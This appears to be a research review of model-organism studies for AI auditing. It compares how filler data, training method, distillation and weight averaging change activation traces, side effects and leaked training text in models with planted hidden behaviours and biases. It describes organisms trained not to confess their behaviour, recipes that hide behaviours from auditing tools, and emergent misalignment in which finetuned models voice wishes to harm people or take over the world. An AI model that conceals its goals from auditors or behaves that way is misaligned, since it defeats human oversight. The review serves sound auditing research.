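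The agents may find nothing, even though half of the effect remains, partly because the tools ignore the size of the shift. In an invented example, an undiluted organism's average difference has 10 units pointing towards cakes and 2 units in an unrelated direction at right angles. The cake part makes up 98% of the vector's length ($10/\sqrt{10^2+2^2}$). If filler halved both parts, the proportion would stay the same, and after rescaling the tools would give the same results. But the organism also learns from the filler. If the cake part shrinks to 5 units while the other part grows to 12, the cake part makes up only 38% of the length, and words about web pages could displace words about cakes in the tools' results. The replacement test offers some support for this explanation. In the 1:2 organisms, undoing the shift slightly *raised* the loss on web text, which Minder and colleagues attribute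 to the shift now containing features of web text as well. A method that could separate the two parts might still detect the cake part.

The type of filler probably matters too. The researchers used web text both as filler and to look for traces, so each added page trained the organism to suppress its shift towards cakes on the same kind of text they later tested it on. An organism that can recognise web pages might learn to suppress the shift there but keep it elsewhere, such as in conversations. The team's emergent-misalignment organisms are weak evidence for this, since some of the trace survived on web text when the filler was ordinary chat. Researchers could test this by training organisms on one kind of filler and looking for traces on several other kinds of text.

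### More varied data or a weaker belief?

There are two possible explanations for the weaker traces. The web text may have made a constant shift less useful, in which case an organism could hold the same belief with a weaker trace. Or it may have interfered with learning the false facts, in which case the weaker trace reflects a weaker belief.

The second explanation is a real possibility, because traces and belief also declined together when Minder and colleagues trained Qwen on fewer synthetic documents. In Llama, mixing in web text also made the traces vanish and weakened the belief. Because the experiment varied only the amount of web text, we can't tell how much of the loss of traces came from the weaker belief.

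Qwen and Gemma provide better evidence for the first explanation, because they were trained on all 40,000 documents at every ratio and lost most of their traces with a much smaller loss of belief. But their belief did weaken, and nobody knows how steeply traces should fall with belief. If a slight weakening were enough to push the relevant words out of the top 20 tokens, the second explanation could account for these models too. Researchers could check this for Qwen with existing data by comparing the traces of two organisms that believe the false facts equally firmly, one diluted and one trained on fewer documents. If the diluted organism had weaker traces, lower belief could not be the reason. Szablewski and colleagues later took a similar approach, comparing organisms that showed their behaviour about equally often.

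Other organisms show that a behaviour can be strong without leaving a readable trace. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained models with hidden behaviours to stay close to the original model on ordinary prompts, and this largely hid the behaviours from methods that compare activations. The medical organisms built by Wang and colleagues had hardly any traces even when trained without chat filler. Every such training recipe scored at least 0.989 on a scale where 1 means that no Patchscope token relates to the planted bias. By contrast, organisms in the collection of Szablewski and colleagues that had learnt about cakes from synthetic documents scored only about 0.75 to 0.78.

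The form of the training data may explain this gap. A model trained on synthetic documents must predict every word of thousands of texts on one subject, and a constant shift towards that subject helps with many of those words. The medical organisms were trained only on which answer to choose, and a shift towards medicine does not help a model choose between two medical answers. The counterexamples in their training data would also have penalised a constant shift towards the biased answer. If this is right, the need for filler depends on how much the target data rewards a constant shift, and a narrow subject alone is a poor guide to whether filler is needed. Wang and colleagues point out that their organisms had no traces for chat filler to remove.

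Minder and colleagues conclude that simple changes to the training data may reduce the traces, and call for more research into making organisms realistic. Their results might suggest a rule of mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without undermining the target behaviour. This is reasonable for organisms trained on synthetic documents, especially if they are used to test tools that read activations. An auditing tool that succeeds on undiluted organisms may only be detecting an artefact of how researchers built them. But the rule leads to different amounts of filler in different organisms. Llama's belief was already weaker at 1:0.1, while Qwen and Gemma tolerated much higher ratios. If researchers applied the rule to each model and then found that Llama's false beliefs were easier to detect than Qwen's, the difference might come from the models or from the amount of web text in their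 training data.

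## Does filler still matter when the behaviour is equally strong?

Filler can still make a large difference, but the direction is hard to predict. Szablewski and colleagues trained pairs of organisms, one with filler and one without, and adjusted the training until both showed the planted behaviour about equally often. They then tried to identify the behaviour from the models' activations. With the tool that gave the clearest results, filler made the behaviour harder to find in two of eight pairs, made it easier to find in two, and had little effect in the other four. This conflicts with Minder and colleagues' earlier experiment, in which web text consistently weakened the traces of planted beliefs.

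### The collection of organisms

Szablewski and colleagues published their study in July 2026 and revised it in October. Each of their 61 organisms has one of three harmless behaviours: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They started from two small models, Google's Gemma 3 1B and OLMo 2 1B, each with about a billion parameters. OLMo's training data is public.

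They planted each behaviour in seven ways. Six of these add a separate round of training to a finished model, using DPO, transcripts or synthetic documents, each with and without filler. The filler is always mixed in at a 1:1 ratio, and comes from C4 web text for documents and from HelpSteer3 for DPO and transcripts.

The seventh method, integrated DPO, has no separate training round for the behaviour. OLMo's developers had used DPO as one stage in turning the pretrained model into a chat model, and the researchers reran that stage with their own pairs mixed in, making up less than 2.5% of the data. They could not rerun Gemma's original training, so they put the finished Gemma through OLMo's DPO stage and planted the behaviour there.

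Combining three behaviours, two base models and seven methods gives 42 organisms. Another 14 repeat the OLMo cake organisms with the training data in a different order, and the last five were trained on a different set of texts about submarines.

### How to match the behaviour rate

If filler lowers an organism's behaviour rate, an auditing tool may do worse simply because there is less behaviour to find. This may have happened with Minder's diluted Llama organisms.

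For each behaviour, Szablewski and colleagues varied the learning rate and the number of training steps until the other organisms showed the behaviour about as often as the integrated organism did. To measure how often, they gave each organism 400 prompts on the relevant topic and sampled five responses per prompt. A language model judged whether each response showed the behaviour, such as recommending a 450°F oven.

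The OLMo organisms ended up with rates of 23% to 31% for cakes, 9% to 15% for Italian food and 75% to 81% for submarines. Within each of the eight pairs, the rates with and without filler differed by less than three percentage points. The researchers also checked that the behaviour rarely appeared on 500 unrelated prompts.

As a further check, the researchers asked an investigator model to guess the behaviour from ordinary replies to unrelated prompts. It usually failed, as intended. But it picked out submarines in the replies of the two OLMo organisms trained on documents about them, so the researchers excluded that pair, which reduced the number of pairs from nine to eight.

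A behaviour rate doesn't measure how prominent the behaviour is in each answer. Two organisms may both mention submarines in three quarters of their answers, one in a passing remark and the other for several paragraphs, and the second will probably be easier to diagnose. In a post about the study, Szablewski and colleagues say they suspect their organisms still differ in ways the rate does not capture.

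Matching behaviour rates also changes what the experiment measures. It tests whether filler hides a behaviour of a given strength, whereas a comparison with a fixed training recipe measures the total effect of adding filler, including any weakening of the behaviour. But an organism trained with filler may need more target examples or larger updates to reach that strength, and these could strengthen the traces that filler weakens. A null result may therefore mean that the two effects cancelled out.

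### Activation oracles and the Jacobian lens

Two of the tools in the study, steering and the logit lens, also appear in Minder's work. The other two are newer.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on a mixture of question answering, classification, and predicting the text around an activation. In one demonstration, a model had learnt to play a game of giving hints about the word "tree" without saying it, and the oracle named both the game and the secret word.

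An oracle can sometimes answer correctly without detecting anything about the model's goals. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text alone. If the text is a question about cakes, the oracle can easily guess "cakes". This matters less in the Lottery experiments, because the researchers ran the organisms on 20 prompts unrelated to the planted behaviour. They also gave the oracle the activation difference between the organism and a reference model, and asked it only to describe what the activations contained.

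For each layer, an investigator model read 250 of these descriptions, covering five prompts, and guessed what training had changed. One judge decided whether the guess named the right topic, and another whether it captured the specific behaviour. The researchers averaged the two verdicts over many guesses to get an accuracy score, and reported the score from the better of two layers. To estimate how often a guess would pass by luck, they had the judge for one behaviour mark guesses about organisms with a different behaviour, and the pass rate stayed below 7%.

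The Jacobian lens, which comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, refines the logit lens by estimating how the layers that the logit lens skips would transform an activation. A small change to the activation $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, alters the final activation $z_s$ at that token and at every later token $s$. The matrix of derivatives records by how much, and the lens uses its average over token positions and a thousand varied prompts:

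$$J_\ell=\text{average of }\;\frac{\partial z_s}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\;\text{ over all positions } s\geq t \text{ and all prompts}$$

The lens multiplies the activation by $J_\ell$ and then converts the result into word probabilities as the logit lens does. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Averaging over many prompts picks out what an activation generally makes a model likely to say, now or later, and removes most of what is specific to one context. The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model's layers.

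The July version of the study instead used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into labelled features. On unrelated prompts, only one of twelve organisms scored above the noise. The revised version moves these results to an appendix.

### What filler changed

The oracle results include two decreases, two increases and four pairs that stayed about the same. The July version had four decreases and two increases, so the tally depends somewhat on how one scores the guesses and which differences one counts. Neither version supports the assumption that an organism with filler is always a harder test.

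The logit lens results pointed more towards lower readability. For this test, Szablewski and colleagues took the 100 most probable tokens at each of 35 positions around the start of a response, added up the probabilities of those related to the behaviour, and averaged the sums over positions to get a score. The table below gives the highest score among the three layers they examined in OLMo.

| Organism pair | Behaviour rate, no filler | Behaviour rate, filler | Lens score, no filler | Lens score, filler |
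|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes, documents | 23.4% | 24.4% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Cakes, transcripts | 30.6% | 29.0% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| Cakes, DPO | 28.5% | 29.7% | 0.07% | 0.03% |
| Italian food, documents | 11.5% | 14.0% | 0.04% | 0.12% |
| Italian food, transcripts | 11.3% | 9.2% | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| Italian food, DPO | 14.5% | 12.9% | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| Submarines, transcripts | 75.2% | 76.6% | 68.7% | 16.2% |
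| Submarines, DPO | 74.9% | 77.5% | 20.8% | 9.5% |

The submarine organisms provide the best evidence that filler can hide a behaviour without weakening it. In the organism trained on transcripts alone, words related to submarines or the military took up more than two thirds of the probability. In the one trained with filler, they took up a sixth, although it mentioned submarines just as often. Most of the other scores are so close to zero that their differences, including the apparent increases for Italian food, may be noise.

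Steering gave too few usable results to show whether the behaviour is harder to uncover with filler or without it. The steered replies seldom revealed it in either model of a pair.

### What mattered besides filler

The source of the target data had a more consistent effect than filler. Szablewski and colleagues replaced the original submarine data, which consisted of rewritten responses, with a new model-generated dataset for the same behaviour. The five organisms they trained on it had similar behaviour rates, but all five were less readable than their counterparts. The gap varied widely, and the training methods ranked in a different order. The researchers have not identified which property of the text is responsible. An experiment that changes the filler and rewrites the target data at the same time could therefore easily lead researchers to attribute the result to the wrong change.

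Planting the behaviour inside the original DPO stage also tended to hide it. In the July results, the integrated organism had the lowest or second-lowest score for oracles and steering in almost every comparison. With the logit lens, however, the integrated OLMo organism with a taste for Italian food scored 2.4%, higher than any of its six counterparts. One could regard integrated training as a very large dose of filler, but the experiment can't separate the effect of dilution from the effects of training on hundreds of thousands of pairs and of learning the behaviour alongside ordinary chat training instead of afterwards.

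The largest contrast came from distillation, in which a student model trains on responses written by a teacher model. The researchers used their organisms as teachers and built each one's students on the other base model, so Gemma learnt from OLMo and OLMo from Gemma. They chose each student's learning rate and stopping point so that its behaviour rate closely matched its teacher's. Oracle accuracy was nevertheless 16.3% for the students, compared with 41.1% for organisms trained directly, which suggests that readability depends on more than how often a model shows the behaviour.

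Part of this gap may be an effect of dilution. The researchers trained students on everything the teacher wrote in response to relevant prompts, whether or not it showed the behaviour. If a teacher favours Italian food in 12% of its answers about food, the other 88% are ordinary answers, and the student trains on those too. So even the students nominally trained without filler saw many benign examples on the same topic, while directly trained organisms without filler saw only examples that showed the behaviour.

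However, some students were easy to read. Their teachers had no planted behaviour but were instructed to act as if they did. These teachers also showed the behaviour in up to 12.5% of responses to unrelated prompts, and some of their students were easy to diagnose from ordinary replies. The researchers therefore can't tell whether this type of teacher leaves clearer traces or only teaches a less contained behaviour.

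The order of the training data made little difference. Across three shuffles of the data for each OLMo cake organism, scores varied much less than they did between training methods. This makes it less likely that the other differences are accidents of a single run. However, the cake organisms were already hard to read, so their scores had little room to vary. Nobody has repeated the submarine runs, where filler had the largest effect on the logit lens.

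### Why do the two studies disagree?

The mixing ratio can't explain the disagreement, because Minder and colleagues already found weaker traces at 1:0.1 and the Lottery study used 1:1. Model size is also an unlikely explanation, since Minder and colleagues' mixing experiment used models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, including the Gemma model from the Lottery study. OLMo might respond to filler unusually for some reason other than its size.

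The duplicates in HelpSteer3 might have made the filler less effective for some pairs, because an organism that sees the same filler repeatedly gets less variety than the ratio suggests. But these duplicates cannot explain why the organisms trained on documents also showed no clear decrease, since those organisms used C4. Some runs were also so short that they drew only about a hundred filler samples, and few of these would have been repeats unless the copies were close together in the data.

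The training objective probably explains part of the difference. Minder's mixing experiment used only synthetic documents, and training on these encourages a constant shift towards their subject more than training on DPO pairs does. Only two of the eight Lottery pairs were trained on documents, and in the three trained with DPO, there may have been little shift for filler to remove. But the submarine organisms had some of the strongest logit-lens traces even though they weren't trained on documents, so the objective alone does not predict the result.

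The cake organisms trained on documents offer the closest comparison, because both studies planted false baking facts and used C4 as filler. With behaviour rates matched, the logit-lens score fell only from 2.4% to 2.1%. Wang and colleagues' Patchscope scores for this group were also close together. This suggests that some of the decrease in the earlier study came from weaker beliefs. But this is only one pair, and Minder's Qwen and Gemma organisms lost most of their traces while keeping much of their belief.

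The two studies also looked for traces in different places. Minder and colleagues read the middle layer at the start of web texts, and their filler was web text too. Szablewski and colleagues ran the logit lens on chat conversations and usually found the clearest signal near the last layer. Their scores at the middle layer were almost all no better than noise, with or without filler. If training on web text suppresses an organism's shift only on web pages, both findings could be correct.

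The two studies also use different reference models. Minder's main comparison subtracts the activations of the model just before the narrow finetuning. The Lottery comparison subtracts those of a checkpoint from before the DPO stage, so even without filler, an organism's activation difference includes a full round of ordinary preference training. Adding more unrelated data might therefore change the overall direction less. When the researchers used a reference model with its own DPO training, the oracle and steering results often stayed similar, but the logit-lens results changed considerably, so the large decrease for submarines may depend partly on the reference model.

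Finally, the organisms differed greatly in how long they trained. Minder's were trained on 40,000 synthetic documents. The Gemma organism trained on documents to prefer Italian food reached the chosen behaviour rate after only 80, and its counterpart with filler reached it after 112 samples, including the filler. Filler is supposed to prevent an organism from overfitting to its subject, but one that stops training so early has had little opportunity to overfit.

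The evidence therefore rules out the ratio as the explanation and makes model size and duplicates poor general explanations. It doesn't show whether matched behaviour, the readout or the length of training made the difference, because all three changed between the studies. Researchers could train the diluted versions of Minder's cake organisms until their beliefs are as strong as those of the undiluted ones, then read both versions on web text and on chat. If the traces returned on both kinds of text, weaker belief would probably explain why they disappeared earlier, but if they returned only on chat, that would point to the choice of text.

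## What else changes in the model when filler is left out or put in?

A model organism can show its planted behaviour reliably and still be worse than the original model at following instructions, reasoning or holding a conversation. An auditor may then notice this damage instead of the planted behaviour, or fail because the organism no longer answers questions properly. Organisms trained mostly on target data tend to lose some abilities and recite their training documents. Filler may prevent some of these problems, but the model can also pick up the filler's style.

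### Abilities lost in narrow training

Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from June 2026, compares three public collections of organisms with the models they came from. The collections are a set of models with emergent misalignment, a set with trained-in personalities, such as poetic or loving ones, and *AuditBench*.

The researchers used three standard benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge; IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions; and XSTest, which measures how often it refuses harmless requests. They also scored the coherence of each model's preferences from 0 to 1, and measured its perplexity on a million tokens of web text. For a text of $n$ tokens, perplexity is

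$$\text{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \pi(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens.

Most organisms still did well on MMLU, but they followed instructions considerably worse and had higher perplexity. Almost all also had less coherent preferences, including emergent-misalignment models of several sizes. No organism came close to its original model across the whole set of tests, and a researcher who checked only MMLU would have missed most of the damage.

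Some organisms also reasoned abnormally. A Qwen 3 14B model from *AuditBench*, trained to defer to users, used its thinking blocks correctly 56% of the time, down from 100% before training. Otherwise it filled them with junk tokens or left them out. One of *AuditBench*'s makers replied that they had deliberately trained the Qwen models without reasoning, in a chat format with no thinking tags, and had hardly used these models. Their main results come from Llama models. If the format caused the problem, adding ordinary chat data in the same format would probably not have prevented it.

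Another reader thought that only the loss of preference coherence might point to something real. The reader argued that perplexity on web text is a poor measure for chat models because it is unclear whether a high value is bad. The drops in MMLU were small and mostly affected models trained to be poetic, flattering or humorous, and one might also expect such models to follow precise instructions less well. The reader was surprised, however, that a Llama model trained for "goodness" got worse at following instructions. In this reader's view, most of the organisms aren't broken, but their planted traits are too salient for a realistic auditing test.

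These objections are reasonable, especially for the personality models. A more basic limitation is that Arcadia Alignment compared the organisms with their original models, not with otherwise identical organisms trained with filler. The tests therefore show that side effects exist, but not that filler would prevent them.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues found that the organism carried on after its own answer and invented the user's next message in 20.3% of 11,060 auditing transcripts. This side effect was unrelated to narrow data. Almost all of these organisms had received extra training against confessing their behaviour with KTO, a method that learns from separate good and bad responses. On average, 11.2% of the training examples contained a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been. After the researchers corrected the data and retrained the models, the rate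 in the worst organism fell from 66.3% of responses to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms.

Three of the retrained Llama organisms kept 95.4% of the original model's performance on four tests of instruction-following. They still sometimes invented facts or wandered off topic, which Sheshadri and colleagues regard as normal for narrow finetuning.

### Leaked training documents

The *AuditBench* organisms trained on synthetic documents sometimes mention PRISM-4, the fictional AI in those documents, for no apparent reason. When a prompt asked what inspired an author to write a book, the flattery organism answered that it was the communication patterns of PRISM-4. Arcadia Alignment collected 18,584 completions from the Qwen versions, using prompts that did not identify them as PRISM-4. Of these completions, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or Nexus, its fictional developer. In a sample of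 300 of these mentions, 41% had no connection to the prompt, which would be about 6% of all completions. About half of the unrelated mentions also described the organism's hidden behaviour as if it were an established fact.

Slocum and colleagues try to prevent this problem by mixing web text with their synthetic documents. Sheshadri and colleagues describe no such filler for their document-trained organisms, so its absence may explain the leaks. Training the same organisms with web text and counting the leaks again would test this.

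Leakage can make an auditing tool look better than it is. The best tool in *AuditBench* has the organism continue many pieces of plain text, with no chat format. With it, the investigator identified the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on document-trained organisms that had been trained with SFT not to confess, and in 82.6% of runs on those trained with KTO. The tool helped much less with organisms trained on transcripts. A tool that gets a model to reproduce its training documents may be of little use on a commercial model that was never trained on a description of its own faults.

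Filler does not always prevent leaks. The transcript-trained organisms saw one ordinary conversation for every conversation about the target behaviour, but at least one still revealed the behaviour it had learnt, which was to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. When the investigator made it write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs.

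A small team of independent researchers has developed a way to search for leaked data, which they describe in a reply to Arcadia Alignment. They give an organism the beginnings of many texts, let it complete them, and compare each completion's perplexity under the organism and under a trusted reference model. On a logarithmic scale, the gap is

$$\log \text{PPL}_{\text{ref}}(x)-\log \text{PPL}_{\text{org}}(x)$$

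If a sentence has a perplexity of 3 under the organism and 30 under the reference model, the gap in log perplexity (natural log) is about 2.3, which suggests that the organism learnt the sentence during finetuning. A common phrase has a low perplexity under both models, so its gap is close to zero.

In many public organisms, including some with backdoors, completions that revealed the planted behaviour often ranked among the top 10 or 100, and some were word-for-word copies of training data. On *AuditBench*, an auditor given the top-ranked completions identified the behaviour 73% of the time on average, and almost always in the document-trained organisms. The team warns that future deceptive models would not reveal their behaviour in this way, so success on current organisms could mislead researchers about how well their tools work.

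Filler might make this search harder by adding other text that the organism has learnt to predict better than the reference model does. But ordinary web pages may have little effect, because the reference model already predicts them fairly well.

### How to measure the side effects

Wang and colleagues argue that researchers should check an organism's abilities and how natural its output is, as well as its behaviour rate. All eleven earlier projects they reviewed had measured the behaviour, but none had fully reported general chat ability.

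They measure knowledge with MMLU and chat quality with MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 questions. For medical organisms, they also measure accuracy on 100 ordinary medical questions. They divide each score by the original model's score and cap the ratio at 1, so an organism gets no credit for outperforming the original.

To test whether the reasoning still looks natural, they give school-level maths problems to both models and keep those that both solve, so that only the reasoning differs. A language model sees a few labelled examples and then guesses which model wrote each new solution. If it is right with frequency $d$, the score is

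$$s=\min\left(2(1-d),\,1\right)$$

Guessing at chance ($d=0.5$) scores 1, and perfect identification scores 0. For activation traces, measured with Patchscope, the score is the share of tokens unrelated to the planted behaviour.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these measures are only proxies for realism, and that researchers could optimise for the scores without making the organisms more realistic.

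### What chat filler does to the reasoning

Wang and colleagues used these measures on Llama 3.1 8B organisms with a medical bias about gender, age or race. They trained each kind using SFT and DPO, both without filler and with chat filler at a ratio of 1:1. The filler came from Dolci, the data used to turn OLMo 3 into a chat model. In all six comparisons, filler made the organism's reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's.

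| Bias | SFT, no filler | SFT, filler | DPO, no filler | DPO, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.950 | 0.804 | 0.970 | 0.884 |
| Race | 0.914 | 0.759 | 0.953 | 0.887 |
| Gender | 0.942 | 0.785 | 0.963 | 0.935 |

The largest drop, from 0.942 to 0.785, means the judge's accuracy rose from roughly 53% to 61%. The change was consistent but moderate, and a judge looking at a single solution would still often be wrong.

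The organisms copied the style of the filler. A quarter of the preferred responses in Dolci use bullet lists. DPO organisms trained with Dolci used them in 11.1% of their reasoning traces, compared with 1.5% for the original model and 2.4% for DPO organisms trained without filler. When the researchers used another chat dataset, UltraFeedback, the reasoning became terse, with about half as many lines as the original model's.

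A control experiment supports this explanation by showing that the filler can produce the change by itself. Wang and colleagues trained models on Dolci alone, without any medical data, and the models' reasoning scored 0.855 with DPO and 0.813 with SFT, close to the scores of the organisms trained on the mixture.

The SFT comparisons are less reliable than the DPO ones. Wang and colleagues scored only organisms that showed the bias often enough with the trigger and rarely enough without it. For age, 9 of 36 SFT organisms passed without filler and 3 of 36 passed with it. For race, 7 of 18 passed without filler and 3 of 18 with it. The few that passed with filler may have needed more aggressive training, which could itself have changed their reasoning. About as many DPO organisms passed with filler as without it, and their reasoning scores still fell.

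Filler also improved relative accuracy on ordinary medical questions from 0.791 to 0.957 in SFT organisms with the gender bias. All DPO organisms with filler matched the original model on MT-Bench. Averaged over all five measures, DPO organisms scored almost the same with filler as without it (for example, 0.956 and 0.958 for age). Filler did not help with activation traces, but these were nearly absent already.

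In some unstable training runs, filler made the planted behaviour stronger. DPO rewards only the difference in probability between the preferred and the rejected response, so training can make both less likely and leave the model unable to write a sensible answer. Wang and colleagues normally prevent this with an extra term that directly raises the probability of the preferred response. When they removed this term, 43% of the age organisms' answers and 70% of the race organisms' answers were unusable. Adding chat filler cut these shares to 3% and 15% and raised the average behaviour rate from about 17% to 60% for age and 51% for race. With the term in place, filler had little effect on the behaviour rate.

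### Older organisms with and without filler

Wang and colleagues also tested the OLMo organisms from the Lottery study, which Szablewski and colleagues had matched by behaviour rate. The original model scored 5.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench. The last two columns show the share of Patchscope tokens related to the planted behaviour.

| Organism pair | MT-Bench, no filler | MT-Bench, filler | Related tokens, no filler | Related tokens, filler |
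|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes, documents | 5.24 | 5.15 | 22.5% | 25.2% |
| Cakes, transcripts | 5.14 | 3.85 | 0% | 0% |
| Cakes, DPO | 5.30 | 5.01 | 0.1% | 0% |
| Italian food, documents | 4.84 | 3.67 | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Italian food, transcripts | 4.56 | 3.79 | 0.2% | 0% |
| Italian food, DPO | 5.19 | 4.60 | 5.5% | 0% |
| Submarines, transcripts | 4.57 | 4.15 | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Submarines, DPO | 5.24 | 5.41 | 0% | 0% |

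The organisms with filler had lower chat scores in seven of the eight pairs. Several of these differences are within the margin of error of about half a point per score, but the drops of more than a point are less likely to be noise. Filler seemed to remove weak activation traces in three pairs, but not the strong traces in the cake organisms trained on documents.

The filler may not have caused all of the damage. Szablewski and colleagues matched the behaviour rates by adjusting the training, and larger updates could also have lowered an organism's chat score.

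Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained models with and without filler, using the same settings. They taught Gemma 2 2B hidden yes-or-no rules, such as buying a car only if it is used, and tested whether an agent could work out the rule from ten of the model's decisions and the output of an interpretability tool. For the filler, they added one example from Dolci or from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, for every four task examples. They hoped this general data would preserve the model's original representations and so help some of the tools.

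The filler did not significantly help the tools that read the model's internals. With the logit lens, for instance, the agent predicted 80.0% of new decisions correctly without filler, 81.9% with Dolci and 82.8% with FineWeb. An agent with no tool scored between 78% and 83%. Filler also slowed training on the most complex rules so much that Zhong and colleagues left those rules out of the comparison.

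Wang and colleagues tested some of these models and found that filler made the side effects worse. The original Gemma scored 7.5 on MT-Bench. Organisms with the three simpler levels of rule scored 6.4 to 6.7 without filler, 5.8 to 6.0 with Dolci, and 4.6 to 4.7 with FineWeb. The judge identified the reasoning of the organisms with filler at least 96% of the time, compared with about 77% without it. MMLU scores hardly changed. The results with filler are consistent, though they come from only one organism for each type of filler and level of rule. Training a chat model on raw web pages may teach it to write like a web page, even when those pages make up only a fifth of the examples.

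### Averaging with the original model

As an alternative to filler, Wang and colleagues recommend averaging the organism's weights with the original model's after training:

$$W_q=(1-q)\,W_0+q\,W_{\text{target}}$$

Here $W_0$ is the original model, $W_{\text{target}}$ is the organism, and $q$ is the organism's share. With a low-rank adapter, this means multiplying the adapter by $q$, so researchers can try many values of $q$ without retraining. The method works if the side effects shrink before the planted behaviour does.

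One DPO organism with the age bias showed it in 72% of the relevant cases before averaging and in about the same share at $q=0.8$. The rate without the trigger did not change either. At $q=0.6$ and below, the bias was too weak to pass the researchers' threshold. As averaging moved the organism closer to the original model, its relative medical accuracy rose from 0.82 to as much as 0.97, and its reasoning score from 0.91 to as much as 1.

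Across all three biases, the averaged organisms had the best combined scores, but the gains over ordinary DPO were only 0.003 to 0.012. Many averaged models also lost the behaviour or had never learnt it properly. Only 58 of 315 passed the thresholds, compared with 34 of 72 DPO organisms before averaging. Researchers therefore need to measure the behaviour again at each value of $q$.

Averaging is unlikely to replace filler in organisms trained on synthetic documents. Shrinking an adapter by a fifth should make the activation difference smaller without changing its direction much, and tools such as Patchscope and the logit lens don't depend on its size. They could probably still detect a strong shift towards cakes, though experiments on the medical organisms could not test this.

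### Do side effects change what auditors find?

Wang and colleagues had an automated investigator audit the 163 medical organisms that passed their behaviour thresholds. The investigator received ten sample answers, could question the organism for up to 15 turns, and in some runs could use an interpretability tool. Wang and colleagues then checked whether an organism's validation scores predicted how much the tools revealed.

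Whether organisms closer to the original model showed more signs of their bias depended on the bias. The table shows correlations between the validation scores and the share of words from the Jacobian lens that related to the bias. A positive number means that organisms closer to the original model had a larger share of these words.

| Validation measure | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.32 | +0.11 | −0.27 |
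| MT-Bench | +0.29 | −0.40 | −0.49 |
| Medical accuracy | +0.49 | +0.01 | −0.33 |
| Natural reasoning | +0.01 | +0.08 | −0.08 |
| Natural activations | −0.22 | +0.17 | +0.24 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that how much an organism revealed about its bias correlated positively with medical accuracy for race and negatively with MT-Bench score for gender. Even on MT-Bench alone, organisms with higher scores revealed more about the race bias but less about the gender and age biases. Validation scores may therefore help predict an audit's outcome for a particular bias, but organisms with better scores are not generally easier or harder to audit.

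One possible reason is that the organisms differ in how openly they reason about the bias. When they chose the biased answer, their reasoning explicitly used the patient's race 79% of the time, gender 44% and age 9%. Across organisms, this rate correlated at 0.79 with the success of an investigator that could only chat. A more capable race organism might explain its biased choice more clearly, while a more capable age organism might find a better medical excuse. This is speculative, and Wang and colleagues did not test it.

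The *Pando* organisms show how such correlations can mislead. Organisms with higher MMLU and MT-Bench scores had rules that were easier to recover, even for an agent that saw only ten correctly labelled decisions and had no other access to the model. The model's general ability could not have helped that agent. Wang and colleagues traced the correlation to the complexity of the rules. Some rules that look complicated depend on only one fact, such as whether the car is used. These are easier to guess, and training a model to follow them damages it less. Once the researchers controlled for complexity, no correlation with general ability remained significant.

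Eighty *Pando* organisms were then retrained with DPO, with each organism's rule kept the same. Changes in the validation scores explained 25% of the variation in how much the logit lens improved or worsened, beyond the effect of the rule's depth. The rule's complexity cannot explain this, since it did not change. But retraining changed the training method, and for some organisms the learning rate, and either change could have affected both the validation scores and the logit lens.

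The same problem appears in the Lottery organisms. Logit-lens scores on their raw activations correlated with MMLU at 0.76, mostly because organisms trained with DPO scored higher on both than those trained with SFT. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that better validation scores cause different audit results.

Chat filler made the reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, so naturalness is the most relevant measure of its effect. In the medical organisms, naturalness did not correlate significantly with the investigator's success, with how openly the organisms reasoned about the bias, or with what the Jacobian lens revealed. Whether the reasoning comes in bullet points may not matter to an auditor. However, these correlations combine organisms trained in five different ways, so filler could still have an effect within one training method that the combined data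 don't show.

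## How much benign data does it take to suppress emergent misalignment?

Published answers range from one benign example for every twenty harmful ones to twelve benign examples for every harmful one. The experiments used different benign data, harmful data and test questions, all of which affect the result.

### The original finding and its replications

Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment in 2025, after finetuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. On questions unrelated to code, the finetuned model sometimes expressed a willingness to harm people or a wish to take over the world, while a version finetuned on secure code did not.

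Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the result in GPT-4o but found it in few other models. They finetuned 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, twice each, and counted a model as misaligned only if the insecure version scored significantly worse than the secure one. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, met this standard in both runs. Three others met it in one run. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study, by Dickson, that found a misalignment rate well under 1% in open models, though still about ten times the rate before finetuning.

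The choice of questions explains part of the dispute. Betley's team measured a misalignment rate of 20% on eight questions they had selected afterwards for their interesting answers, and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore wrote 240 unfinished sentences for models to complete, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek finetuned on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the version finetuned on insecure code wrote about threatening the person with a gun. But completing sentences is a different task from answering questions, so a model that passes one test could still fail the other.

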